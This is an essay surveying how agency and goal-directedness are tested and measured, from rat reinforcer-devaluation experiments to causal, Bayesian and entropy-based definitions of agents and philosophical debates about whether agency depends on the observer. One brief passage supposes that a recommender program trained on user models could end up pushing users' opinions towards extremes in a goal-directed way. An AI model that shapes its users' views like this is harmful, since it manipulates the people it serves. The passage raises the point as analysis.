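Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by changing the value of the food. Hungry rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type whatever they did. Adams and Dickinson then paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. This gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food.

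Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a stronger dislike in one group did not explain the difference. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

The test has to withhold the food because its bad taste could otherwise discourage the rats from pressing. As Bouton (2021) explains in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, the rats never experienced the spoiled food as a result of pressing. They seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

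It matters how a rat learns that food has lost its value. In several experiments, Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson made rats ill once after they had pressed a lever for sugar solution. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar again since the illness. Robert Rescorla, however, found that rats responded less even without a second taste.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, offered a way to reconcile these results. They trained thirsty rats to perform a sequence of two actions, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sugar. A single bout of illness reduced the action nearest to the reward but not the earlier one. When the rats tasted the sugar again before the test, the earlier action declined too. Balleine and colleagues suggest that a simpler,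 Pavlovian process, in which signals of food directly arouse or suppress behaviour, partly controls the action just before the reward, while earlier actions depend on the reward's value as the animal has experienced it.

Devaluation tests can therefore produce both false negatives and false positives. A rat that keeps pressing may have the right kind of goal but not yet know that the food is bad, while one that stops may do so through a process that doesn't represent pressing as a means to anything.

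### When the goal drops out

A rat with extended practice may keep pressing the lever after the food has been devalued, even though it would refuse the food if offered it. Psychologists call this a habit. The usual explanation is that the rat has come to associate the box directly with pressing, and no longer presses to get the food.

Brain damage can have a similar effect. Rats normally respond to a change in the value of food after limited training, but *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex did not.

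Practice alone doesn't seem to explain habits. Dickinson argued that habits form when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses a lever and how much food it gets. A well-trained rat presses at such a steady rate that it rarely finds out what would happen if it pressed more or less. As evidence, he pointed out that even a little training can produce a habit if the rate of pressing makes little difference to the rate of reward.

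Bouton and his colleagues found that extensive practice does not always create a habit. They trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards, devaluing the reward still reduced pressing, although about 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit when rats are free to press throughout a session. Habits did form when every tone brought at least one reward, but not when only half the tones did. Bouton proposes that animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward is fully predictable. He also reports that an unexpected reward or a move to different surroundings can reverse a habit, making the behaviour depend on its goal again.

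Some rats never seem to lose this sensitivity. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions. Experimenters devalued the alcohol by letting the rats drink some just before a test. The rats then pressed the lever for alcohol less than they did after drinking sugar solution. With training, sensitivity rose in some rats and fell in others.

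As Dickinson put it, the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training behind it. So the devaluation test classifies a behaviour at a particular time rather than the whole animal. A rat may keep pressing a lever from habit after the food has been devalued, then refuse the food itself, in which case its pressing fails the test even though its eating passes.

### Weakening the link between lever and food

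Another way to test the rat is to leave the food as good as ever and make pressing less useful for getting it. This is called contingency degradation. The experimenter starts delivering the food when the rat is not pressing as well. In do-notation, the contingency is

ΔP = P(food | do(press)) − P(food | do(not press))

If a rat has a 5 per cent chance of food in each second that it presses and no chance when it doesn't, ΔP is 0.05. If free food then arrives at the same rate when the rat is not pressing, ΔP falls to zero. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so a rat whose pressing depended only on how often food followed it would have no reason to stop.

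Experimenters often give each animal two actions that earn different rewards, then weaken the link between only one action and its reward. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, for example, rats received one reward both for free and by working for it, but had to work for the other. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* used ten days of such training. The experimenters also swapped the rewards, so that each lever produced what the other had before, and then devalued one of them. To respond correctly, an animal had to follow the new arrangement instead of the old one.

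Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, describe goal-directed actions as sensitive both to the value of their consequences and to their relationship with those consequences. An animal can show one sensitivity without the other. *Chronic corticosterone administration induces negative valence and impairs positive valence behaviors* reports on mice that had trained for a long time. Feeding them one of their rewards beforehand made no clear difference to how much they worked for it, yet they performed an action much less when its link with its reward had weakened. The null result might only mean that the feeding did not reduce the reward's value enough. But if the result holds up, these mice were tracking what their action did without tracking how much they currently wanted the reward.

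### Agents as systems that would adapt

The rat experiments test for a particular goal the experimenter already has in mind. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) generalize the idea in *Discovering Agents*, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably charge a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size can also succeed in blocking a pipe, but only by accident, because it would not grow to fit a wider pipe.

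An earlier formal definition, by Laurent Orseau and his colleagues, classes a system as an agent if mentioning an objective makes a description of its actual behaviour much shorter. Kenton and colleagues object that this could class the rock as an agent, since it behaves as an agent trying to block the pipe would. They also point out that if a system makes only a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already too short to compress. The same system might still choose differently if the consequences changed.

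Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares in a row. Its choice to go left or right is the variable D. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise.

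D, X and U are object-level variables, which describe what happens on one occasion. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the variables that influence it. For the mouse's position, the mechanism variable is p, and for the cheese it is q. For the mouse's choice, it is the mouse's policy, such as "go right". If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

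The best policy therefore depends on both p and q:

| p | q | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance if it goes left | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that goes right every day under the conditions in the top row might be after the cheese, or it might just turn right regardless. Moving the cheese to the left on most days distinguishes the two, because only a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left once it has had a chance to learn of the change.

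The distinction between object-level and mechanism variables matters because of this proviso. Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. If an experimenter picks it up in one round and puts it in the left-hand square, she sets the object-level variable X for that round, and the mouse cannot adapt because it had no warning. If she changes the ice in every round, she alters p, which is part of a mechanism, and the mouse can learn to compensate. Contingency degradation and outcome devaluation also change mechanisms. The first changes the one that connects pressing with food, and the second changes the one that connects food with its value to the rat.

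### Finding decisions and goals

The mouse would respond to changes in both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because the ice affects whether it reaches the cheese. Kenton and colleagues show how to test this. If the experimenter makes the cheese arrive wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese stops adapting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

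They express this as a procedure that starts from a chosen list of variables and produces a diagram showing which are decisions and which are goals:

1. Hold every variable fixed except two. Change one of these and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow from the one that changed to the one that responded. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanism variables.
2. Take each arrow from one mechanism to another, for example from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. Cut W off from everything it influences, and test whether V's mechanism still responds. If so, W may matter for its own sake.
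3. Reconnect W and cut V off from everything V influences. If V's mechanism now stops responding, it was responding because of what V could bring about. An arrow that passes both tests is called a terminal edge.
4. Wherever there is a terminal edge from W's mechanism to V's, label V a decision and W a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent.

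In the mouse example, arrows run from both p and q to the policy. The arrow from q is terminal because nothing in the model lies beyond the cheese, so there are no later effects to cut off and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. It stops responding to the cheese's location if its choices have no effect on its own position. The arrow from p fails step 2 because the ice no longer matters once the mouse's position doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore labels D a decision and U a utility, and leaves X as an ordinary event between them.

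Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right diagram under several assumptions. Agents must always choose what is best for them and must not switch between equally good policies without a reason. The experimenter must be able to set each mechanism to any deterministic rule, and the agents must be able to learn about these changes. Each agent's decisions must lead to its own utilities, and different agents' parts of the diagram must be separate. Real animals do not always choose what is best for them, and few experimenters could carry out every intervention outside a simulation.

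Another assumption is that only decisions respond to changes for the sake of their effects. This is close to the definition of an agent, so the proof gives no independent support for the claim that such responsiveness amounts to agency. The procedure can also miscount agents. If a person and a robot assistant share a single goal, it treats all their decisions as those of one agent.

The approach is useful even for someone who rejects the definition, because it can distinguish a side effect from a system's systematic influence. For example, a program that recommends articles may also make its users' opinions more extreme. An earlier proposal was to reward the program for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would gain nothing by changing the actual user. But developers commonly build such a model from data on past users' behavior. If people started reacting differently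 to recommended articles, the model's predictions would change, and so would the program's policy. The program would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way under the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, regardless of what its designers intended.

### The thermostat and the rewired heater

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, so the thermostat turns the device on. This makes the room colder, but the thermostat leaves the device on however low the temperature falls.

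A thermostat can cope with an open window because heating still raises the temperature. Rewiring the heater changes what the thermostat's action does, and the thermostat cannot adapt to that. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat is not an agent.

They add, however, that designers who knew about the unusual heater would probably have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, would have adapted, and so count as an agent under their definition. The same is true of almost any artefact. For example, a plumber who blocks a pipe with a rock would have picked a larger rock for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together would also have adapted. In both cases one could call the person the agent and the object her tool, but this answer is harder to apply when the creator is not a person.

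### Which is the agent, the policy or its training?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by adjusting its policy so that it earns more reward. Engineers often freeze the policy after training and then use it. If the consequences of its actions later change, the frozen policy stays the same, whereas different consequences during training would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the training process is an agent and that the frozen policy, in general, is not.

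The policy seems a better candidate for the agent than the training process that produced it. When a robot crosses a warehouse, its policy steers it past the shelves, and its training may have ended months earlier. If the training process were the agent, no agent would be acting in the warehouse after training ended.

Kenton and colleagues regard the result as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This is persuasive as an explanation of behaviour, since a policy that always goes right because cheese used to be on the right makes sense only given its training. But asking where a tendency came from is different from asking what has it now. Philosophers who derive an organism's norms from natural selection do not usually conclude that selection acts instead of the organism.

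The same difficulty affects simple organisms. If a nutrient carried a poison that *E. coli* could not detect, an individual bacterium would probably keep swimming towards it and die. The lineage might adapt over many generations, as selection favoured bacteria that avoided the nutrient. Yet the individual has a metabolism to maintain and is the standard example of minimal agency. Something can therefore have norms of its own and still fail to respond when the effects of its actions change.

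A policy that can remember earlier events may adapt when its actions have new consequences, even though its parameters stay the same. For example, a program trained in many mazes, with cheese on the left in some and on the right in others, may learn to try one side and switch after a few failures. If someone moves the cheese after training has ended, this program changes sides. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* calls this contextual adaptation. It contrasts this with parametric adaptation, in which the parameters change, as when a robotic gripper compensates for a finger that has become less responsive.

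The program with a memory can pass the test for changes its training prepared it for, even if it fails when cheese becomes poisonous. The training process can pass for a wider range of changes, but only while it is running. These results are compatible because they concern different systems over different periods. Anyone applying the test therefore needs to specify which system is being tested, what has changed, and how the system could have detected the change. A rat with a habit resembles a frozen policy while the habit lasts. However, an unexpected reward can restore the rat's sensitivity to its goal, whereas a policy without memory stays the same until someone resumes its training.

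The verdict also depends on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues consider a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the procedure labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If the researcher leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself is labelled as the decision. If she leaves out only the readings, the blueprint is still the decision, but the thermometer becomes the goal. These labels are reasonable, since people do sometimes design a blueprint to get a certain thermometer, but they describe a model of the situation and can change when the model does.

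The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. Some learning programs consist of a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action would bring, and an "actor", which chooses the action that the critic rates highest. In a detailed model, these are two agents with different goals, because the actor tries only to follow the critic's advice and the critic tries only to make accurate estimates. In a coarser model, a single agent pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models, but they warn against a mixed one in which only the critic counts as an agent, because it would suggest that the program is not trying to affect the reward.

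### Does robust adaptation require a causal model?

A mouse that follows the cheese after a few failures doesn't need to know anything about ice. But a system that adapted well to a very wide range of changes without trial and error would seem to need some knowledge of how its world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*.

They consider a decision whose result depends on variables in the environment. These variables form a causal model, which consists of arrows showing which variables influence which, and probabilities saying how. Interventions then alter the variables, for example by fixing one at a certain value, shifting it or adding noise. For each intervention, the agent knows what has changed but gets no opportunity to practise. Its regret, δ, is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible:

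δ = E[U under the best policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]

If the agent has zero regret under every such intervention and every mixture of them, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences its utility. If its regret is small, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate model. The errors in that model shrink in proportion to the regret, though some weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for all these interventions.

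The proof uses the points at which an agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor has to label each patient on a ward as infected or not, gets a point for every correct label, and has no information about individual patients. Her best label is "infected" if more than half the patients are. She learns that a share r of them have received a drug that weakens immunity, and that treatment has cured all the others. If the drug leads to infection with probability a, the infected share is ra, and her best label changes when ra = 0.5. If she always chooses the best label and switches at r = 0.625, she is acting as if a = 0.8. By finding where she switches for many different mixtures of interventions, one could recover every probability in the model, including those for variables that she never observes directly.

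Records alone often fit more than one causal model, just as the records of the lamps fitted more than one account of what the lamps were for. If two variables always vary together, the data may not show which influences the other. The theorem therefore implies that an agent that learns only from such data, however much it has, cannot adapt well to every intervention unless it can rely on further assumptions.

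The theorem applies to almost all decision problems of the relevant kind, except finely balanced cases in which a variable has no effect on expected utility. It also requires that the best policy depend on the environment, since otherwise an agent could do well without knowing anything about it. The agent must cope with interventions on every environmental variable, which is much more than most animals or machines can do. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle only a narrower range of interventions to have less complete causal knowledge.

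The most restrictive condition is that the agent's decision must not affect the result by changing the environment. A doctor who classifies patients or a program that labels images meets this condition. The icy-floor mouse does not, because its choice affects its position and therefore whether it gets the cheese, and the same problem arises for a robot moving through a building. Richens and Everitt think they could extend the proof to such cases, because the condition mainly simplifies the proof.

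According to the theorem, an agent that succeeds across many interventions must have a policy that contains the same information as a causal model. The theorem leaves open how the agent stores or uses that information, so the agent need not have anything like a diagram inside it. A gigantic lookup table that listed the best choice for every intervention would satisfy the theorem as well as a scientist would, for the same reason that Block's machine could hold a sensible conversation.

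*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the definition by Kenton and colleagues and makes knowledge of consequences an explicit requirement. What it calls functional agency requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each ability comes in degrees, and a thermostat lacks the last two entirely. If Richens and Everitt are right, a system that adapts well enough to a wide enough range of changes must have the information needed to relate actions to outcomes, at least in the decisions their theorem covers.

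The paper describes functional agency as autonomy in choosing means, and contrasts it with the stronger autonomy of a system that generates its own ends. The delivery robot that learned to avoid vibration has functional agency but does not generate its own ends.

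## Is agency in the system or in the way we describe it?

The procedure that Kenton and colleagues devised can label the same thermometer as a decision in one model and as a goal in another, depending only on which variables the researcher includes. Perhaps, then, when we call something an agent, we are reporting how we chose to describe it rather than a fact about the thing itself.

### The intentional stance

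Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, so we expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven even if we don't know whether it contains springs or a chip. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever makes sense given both.

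Anyone who plays against a chess program uses the intentional stance. A player expects to lose an undefended queen because they treat the program as if it wants to win and can see the queen. Nobody could predict that move by tracing currents through the computer's circuits.

Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires. He thought nothing further was needed. This view is attractive because we credit other people with beliefs on the same evidence, without inspecting their brains. It also doesn't make everything an agent. A desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and physics already predicts that path.

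### Why Dennett thought the patterns were real

Useful descriptions can be fictions. The philosopher Robert Nozick pressed this point by imagining aliens who can calculate every physical process around us. They could predict everything we do without mentioning beliefs, so beliefs might be only a shortcut for creatures who cannot do those calculations.

*Dennett y el realismo fisicista* recounts Dennett's reply that an alien who calculated all of this would still miss something real. Suppose the alien predicts each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she orders some shares. She could have ordered them by phone or by email, in thousands of different wordings, and the effect on the market would have been the same. In every case, she wants the shares and believes that this is how to get them. An alien who only follows particles would predict what she does without noticing what the alternatives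 have in common.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a more general account. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anyone has found it. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which each cell is on or off. One small shape, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To predict where it will be after 400 steps, we can update every cell 400 times or move the shape 100 cells along the diagonal. The second method takes much less work, but it fails if the glider hits something. Dennett thought we make a similar trade-off when we use beliefs and desires to predict what people will do.

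Dennett also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A bus's centre of gravity helps to explain why the bus tips over on a bend, even though it isn't a part that a mechanic could remove. Dennett contrasted it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. Both points are well defined, but we have reason to take only the centre of gravity seriously, because it is useful in a scientific theory.

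It is hard to say how realist this makes him, because he allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, with no further fact to settle which is correct. Millhouse (2021) also finds the account's degree of realism unclear and proposes a stricter test based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. A short program can translate the memory of a chess computer into positions on a board. With enough ingenuity, someone could read a chess game into the ripples on a pond, but the translating program would have to contain more or less the whole game. The test therefore excludes many far-fetched interpretations without relying on what anyone finds useful.

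### Indispensable, or only "as if"?

In *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), the philosopher Christian List sets a stricter test than usefulness, arguing that we should accept as real whatever our best explanations of the world require, as physicists accept electromagnetic fields. Suppose drivers slow down at a bend because they believe there is a speed camera. Their brains differ in many ways, and a neuron-by-neuron account of each driver would leave out the belief that explains why they all slowed down. On List's view, intentional agency belongs to a higher level of description than neurons do but is no less real. List and Philip Pettit have applied similar reasoning to companies and other organised groups, and this reasoning does not exclude machines.

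It is hard to establish that an explanation is indispensable. DiFrisco and Gawne think biologists can explain wound healing well without agency, while Ball thinks they would lose something by leaving it out. List's test reasonably turns the question of what is real into a question about the best science, but it can't give a settled answer where the science is unsettled.

Samir Okasha maintains a distinction between being an agent and behaving as if one were, which Dennett tried to dissolve. Economists have proved that if a person's choices are consistent in certain ways, we can represent her as maximising a utility function, whatever is going on in her head. Natural selection can similarly shape a bird to forage as if it had calculated the most efficient route. For Okasha, whether either is really an agent, with psychological states that produce the behaviour, is a separate question.

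Okasha does not think, however, that we are free to describe anything "as if" it had goals. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he argues that this description suits an organism only if its traits have a unity of purpose, meaning that they work together towards one overall end. But some genes spread by destroying sperm that lack them, which can reduce the fertility of the animal that carries them. The more such conflict an organism contains, the less sense it makes to credit it with a goal, and the amount of conflict doesn't depend on the observer.

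Dennett and Okasha would disagree most clearly about two systems that behave alike in every possible circumstance but work differently inside, such as a person and Block's lookup machine. We could predict both equally well by taking the intentional stance. Dennett could reply that nobody could build the lookup machine, so anything that behaves that well in practice will have a richer organisation. That is probably true, but he would then be conceding that good prediction is evidence of the right organisation, which is a weaker claim than that good prediction is all there is to agency.

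### Agency as something people grant

English grammar treats "the boy" the same way in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", but some languages mark the thrower differently from the one who falls. In Samoan, for example, these markings give anthropologists clues about whom speakers regard as an agent, and when. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on this kind of research to argue that agency is something people ascribe to one another, and sometimes to machines, as part of holding them to account, rather than a property that an individual has.

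Timaite and Castelle take their framework from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. It has two dimensions, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to do something, and having a duty to do it. They compared six definitions of agents from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and design, but only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, included anticipation or any kind of accountability.

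This view helps make sense of cases that are puzzling if we look only at the machine. California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate, and such a decision changes the car's standing rather than its software. In an experiment with ChatGPT, some participants saw the chatbot as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle also suspect that much talk of "agentic" AI is motivated by a wish to avoid blame, which may be easier for a company that persuades the public that its product acts for itself.

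Agency can't consist only in being treated as an agent, because people can be mistaken about what is an agent. Medieval European courts tried pigs for killing children, and if treatment were enough, those pigs would have been agents in the towns that tried them. A toddler who throws a cup has done something even if nobody holds her accountable, and bacteria were swimming towards food long before anyone existed to treat them as agents. People also usually give reasons for holding someone accountable, such as that the defendant knew what he was doing. Timaite and Castelle describe how societies decide who must answer for what, which is closer to responsibility than to agency in the full sense.

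### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and consider a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A "device" description is a rule that gives the next output from what has happened so far. An "agent" description consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually does what best serves that goal.

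Some systems are much easier to describe as agents than as devices, or the other way round. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is entirely reactive. It can choose a strong move straight from the position on the board, without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would mean listing a vast number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is cold, heat it" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees".

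To compare the two kinds of description, Orseau and colleagues start by giving each a probability of one half and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour under agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals and error rates considered. M_d is the corresponding average for device descriptions.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next step depends on its previous step and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible steps in each, which gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. An agent has one of the four balloons as its goal and takes a best step towards it with probability 1 − ε, where ε is its error rate. A lower number in the results means that the description predicted the path better.

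| Path | −ln M_d (device) | −ln M_g (agent) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device (probability 0.92) |

The straight path is e^(18.16 − 11.31), or about 940, times as probable on the agent description as on the device description, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 0.999. The clumsy route to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because a simple reactive rule would rarely reach the balloon. Another path, which headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one, looked like a device's at first, but very much like an agent's once Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally.

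The random path shows a weakness of comparing only two descriptions. A hypothesis that each step was a fair choice among four would score 100 × ln 4, or about 138.6, which is better than either description. The figure of 0.92 therefore means only that "device" fit the path better than the other description did, though both fit poorly.

The verdicts also depend on which goals the calculation includes. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that one may be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls, but their calculation included only goals about balloons.

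Orseau and colleagues would prefer to include every device and every goal that a computer program can express, and to treat shorter programs as more probable. This creates a problem, because a device can contain a general planning program and a goal. Any agent can therefore be redescribed as a device whose program is longer by only a fixed amount, however long the agent is observed. Penalizing devices for computing time as well as length heavily penalizes such imitation, but if agents' planning time is not penalized, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability, which depends on what the observer already knows and assumes.

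### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of classifying a system as either an agent or a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

Since a system can pursue a goal badly, they build a prediction for every level of success. For each expected utility that a policy could achieve, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal and the level of success. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts best. For a single decision D with n options, where S is what the system observes and π is its actual policy, the definition is

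MEG(π) = max over π* of E_π[ log π*(D | S) − log(1/n) ]

Consider a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, each equally often. It gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it goes the other way. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability q. The predicting policies are those that go towards the cheese with some probability p, and the best prediction has p equal to q. Random guessing gives each option a probability of one half, so

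MEG = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + ln 2

The results, in nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), are:

- If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the first two terms are zero and the score is ln 2, or 0.693.
- If it goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the score is −0.179 − 0.322 + 0.693, or about 0.193.
- If it chooses at random, the score is 0.

MacDermott and colleagues give scores of 0.69 and 0.19 for the first two cases, and prove that random choice always scores zero. The score falls quickly as mistakes become more frequent, so a mouse that is right four times out of five scores little more than a quarter of the maximum.

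A mouse that always turns right is completely predictable, but it scores zero for wanting cheese because it reaches the cheese only half the time. It would score 0.693 for wanting to be on the right. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues consider a class of possible utility functions, so the score still depends on which goals someone chose to include.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.693. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be an accident. Anyone who prefers a negative score for such a mouse can multiply it by −1 whenever the system does worse than chance.

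The score stays the same if all the utilities are doubled, as it should, and it is zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect. It also grows with the size of the task. Ten choices like the mouse's allow a score of up to 6.93, so a higher score may only reflect more opportunity to gather evidence.

MacDermott and colleagues' MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than chance does, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a mechanical rule. This choice of comparison is MEG's most important feature for questions about agency. A thermostat that always switches correctly would get the highest possible MEG score, ln 2 for each decision, even though a one-line rule predicts its behaviour just as well. Dennett wanted the intentional stance to be both reliable and economical. MEG tests only whether it is reliable, so a system can score highly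 even when the intentional stance saves us no effort.

### Four choices behind every verdict

Both measures need someone to supply the inputs, the outputs and the possible goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable. They say that any judgement about a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments. They divide the account by Barandiaran and colleagues into four conditions and argue that each depends on such a commitment.

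- **Individuality.** Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. We can likewise draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and this can change which policy is best for "it".
- **Source of action.** A wall that a wrecking ball knocks down is not the source of its own fall, whereas a bird is the source of its wingbeats. But formal tests of this, such as the one by Kenton and colleagues, depend on which variables the researcher includes.
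- **Goals.** We can say that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, has the goal of setting the temperature to 20. A reward function that gives zero whatever happens is consistent with any behaviour at all, because every action is then equally good. To say which goals are meaningful, we need an extra principle, such as a preference for simple ones.
- **Adaptivity.** A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in output counts, and fixed if only a change in the policy counts.

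Abel and colleagues describe these commitments as arbitrary. They present the argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame for later work.

The argument seems strong for goals and adaptivity, at least when we have only a record of inputs and outputs, but it is weaker for individuality. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the boundary. We can draw a line around half a bacterium and a drop of the water next to it, but that combination does not keep itself going, whereas the whole bacterium does. An observer's ability to draw other boundaries therefore does not undermine this condition. A learning program produces no boundary of its own, so the researcher has to choose one.

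### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the details of the measures, mainly MEG. They imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. MEG gives this mouse a score of zero, which seems right, but they point out that zero is also the highest score it could have got. It can therefore mean that the mouse doesn't want cheese or that it had no chance to show that it does.

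Their best objection concerns how finely we describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might want to win, or to win in under two hours. If these goals would lead to the same behaviour, no record of that behaviour can separate them. Interventions can help, since a mouse that ignores the cheese after a meal of seeds probably just wanted to stop being hungry. But each intervention rules out only some possibilities, and finer descriptions always remain. The same is true of people, who often couldn't say exactly what they wanted. This suggests that goals are somewhat indefinite, rather than that nobody has any.

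Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If the two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard note that failing to measure something doesn't show that it is absent. They conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits a certain model, and that researchers should instead watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations.

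### Is a relative property arbitrary?

A passenger seated on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 150 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Her speed depends on which frame of reference we choose, but it is not a matter of opinion, because anyone who measures it correctly in the same frame will get the same answer.

The same is true of MEG. Once we have fixed the goal and the options, the mouse that finds the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.193 whoever does the calculation. Abel and colleagues may be right that every verdict on agency needs a frame, but their examples don't show that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They seem to recognise this when they ask which principles for choosing frames are defensible, since there would be nothing to defend if any choice were as good as another. Rajcic and Søgaard are also too quick to conclude that, because a score depends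 on a model, it isn't objective.

Velocities can be converted from one frame to another by a rule. If one frame moves at speed u relative to another, in the same direction as the passenger, her speed in the moving frame is v′ = v − u, where v is her speed in the other frame (at speeds far below that of light). Nobody has yet given a rule that converts a verdict on agency from one choice of variables to another. But some facts hold under every choice, just as whether two trains collide is the same in every frame. If someone moves the cheese and the mouse follows it, that remains true whether we call the mouse an agent, a device or part of a larger system that includes the experimenter. Results of interventions are therefore a better foundation than the labels we give them in a model.

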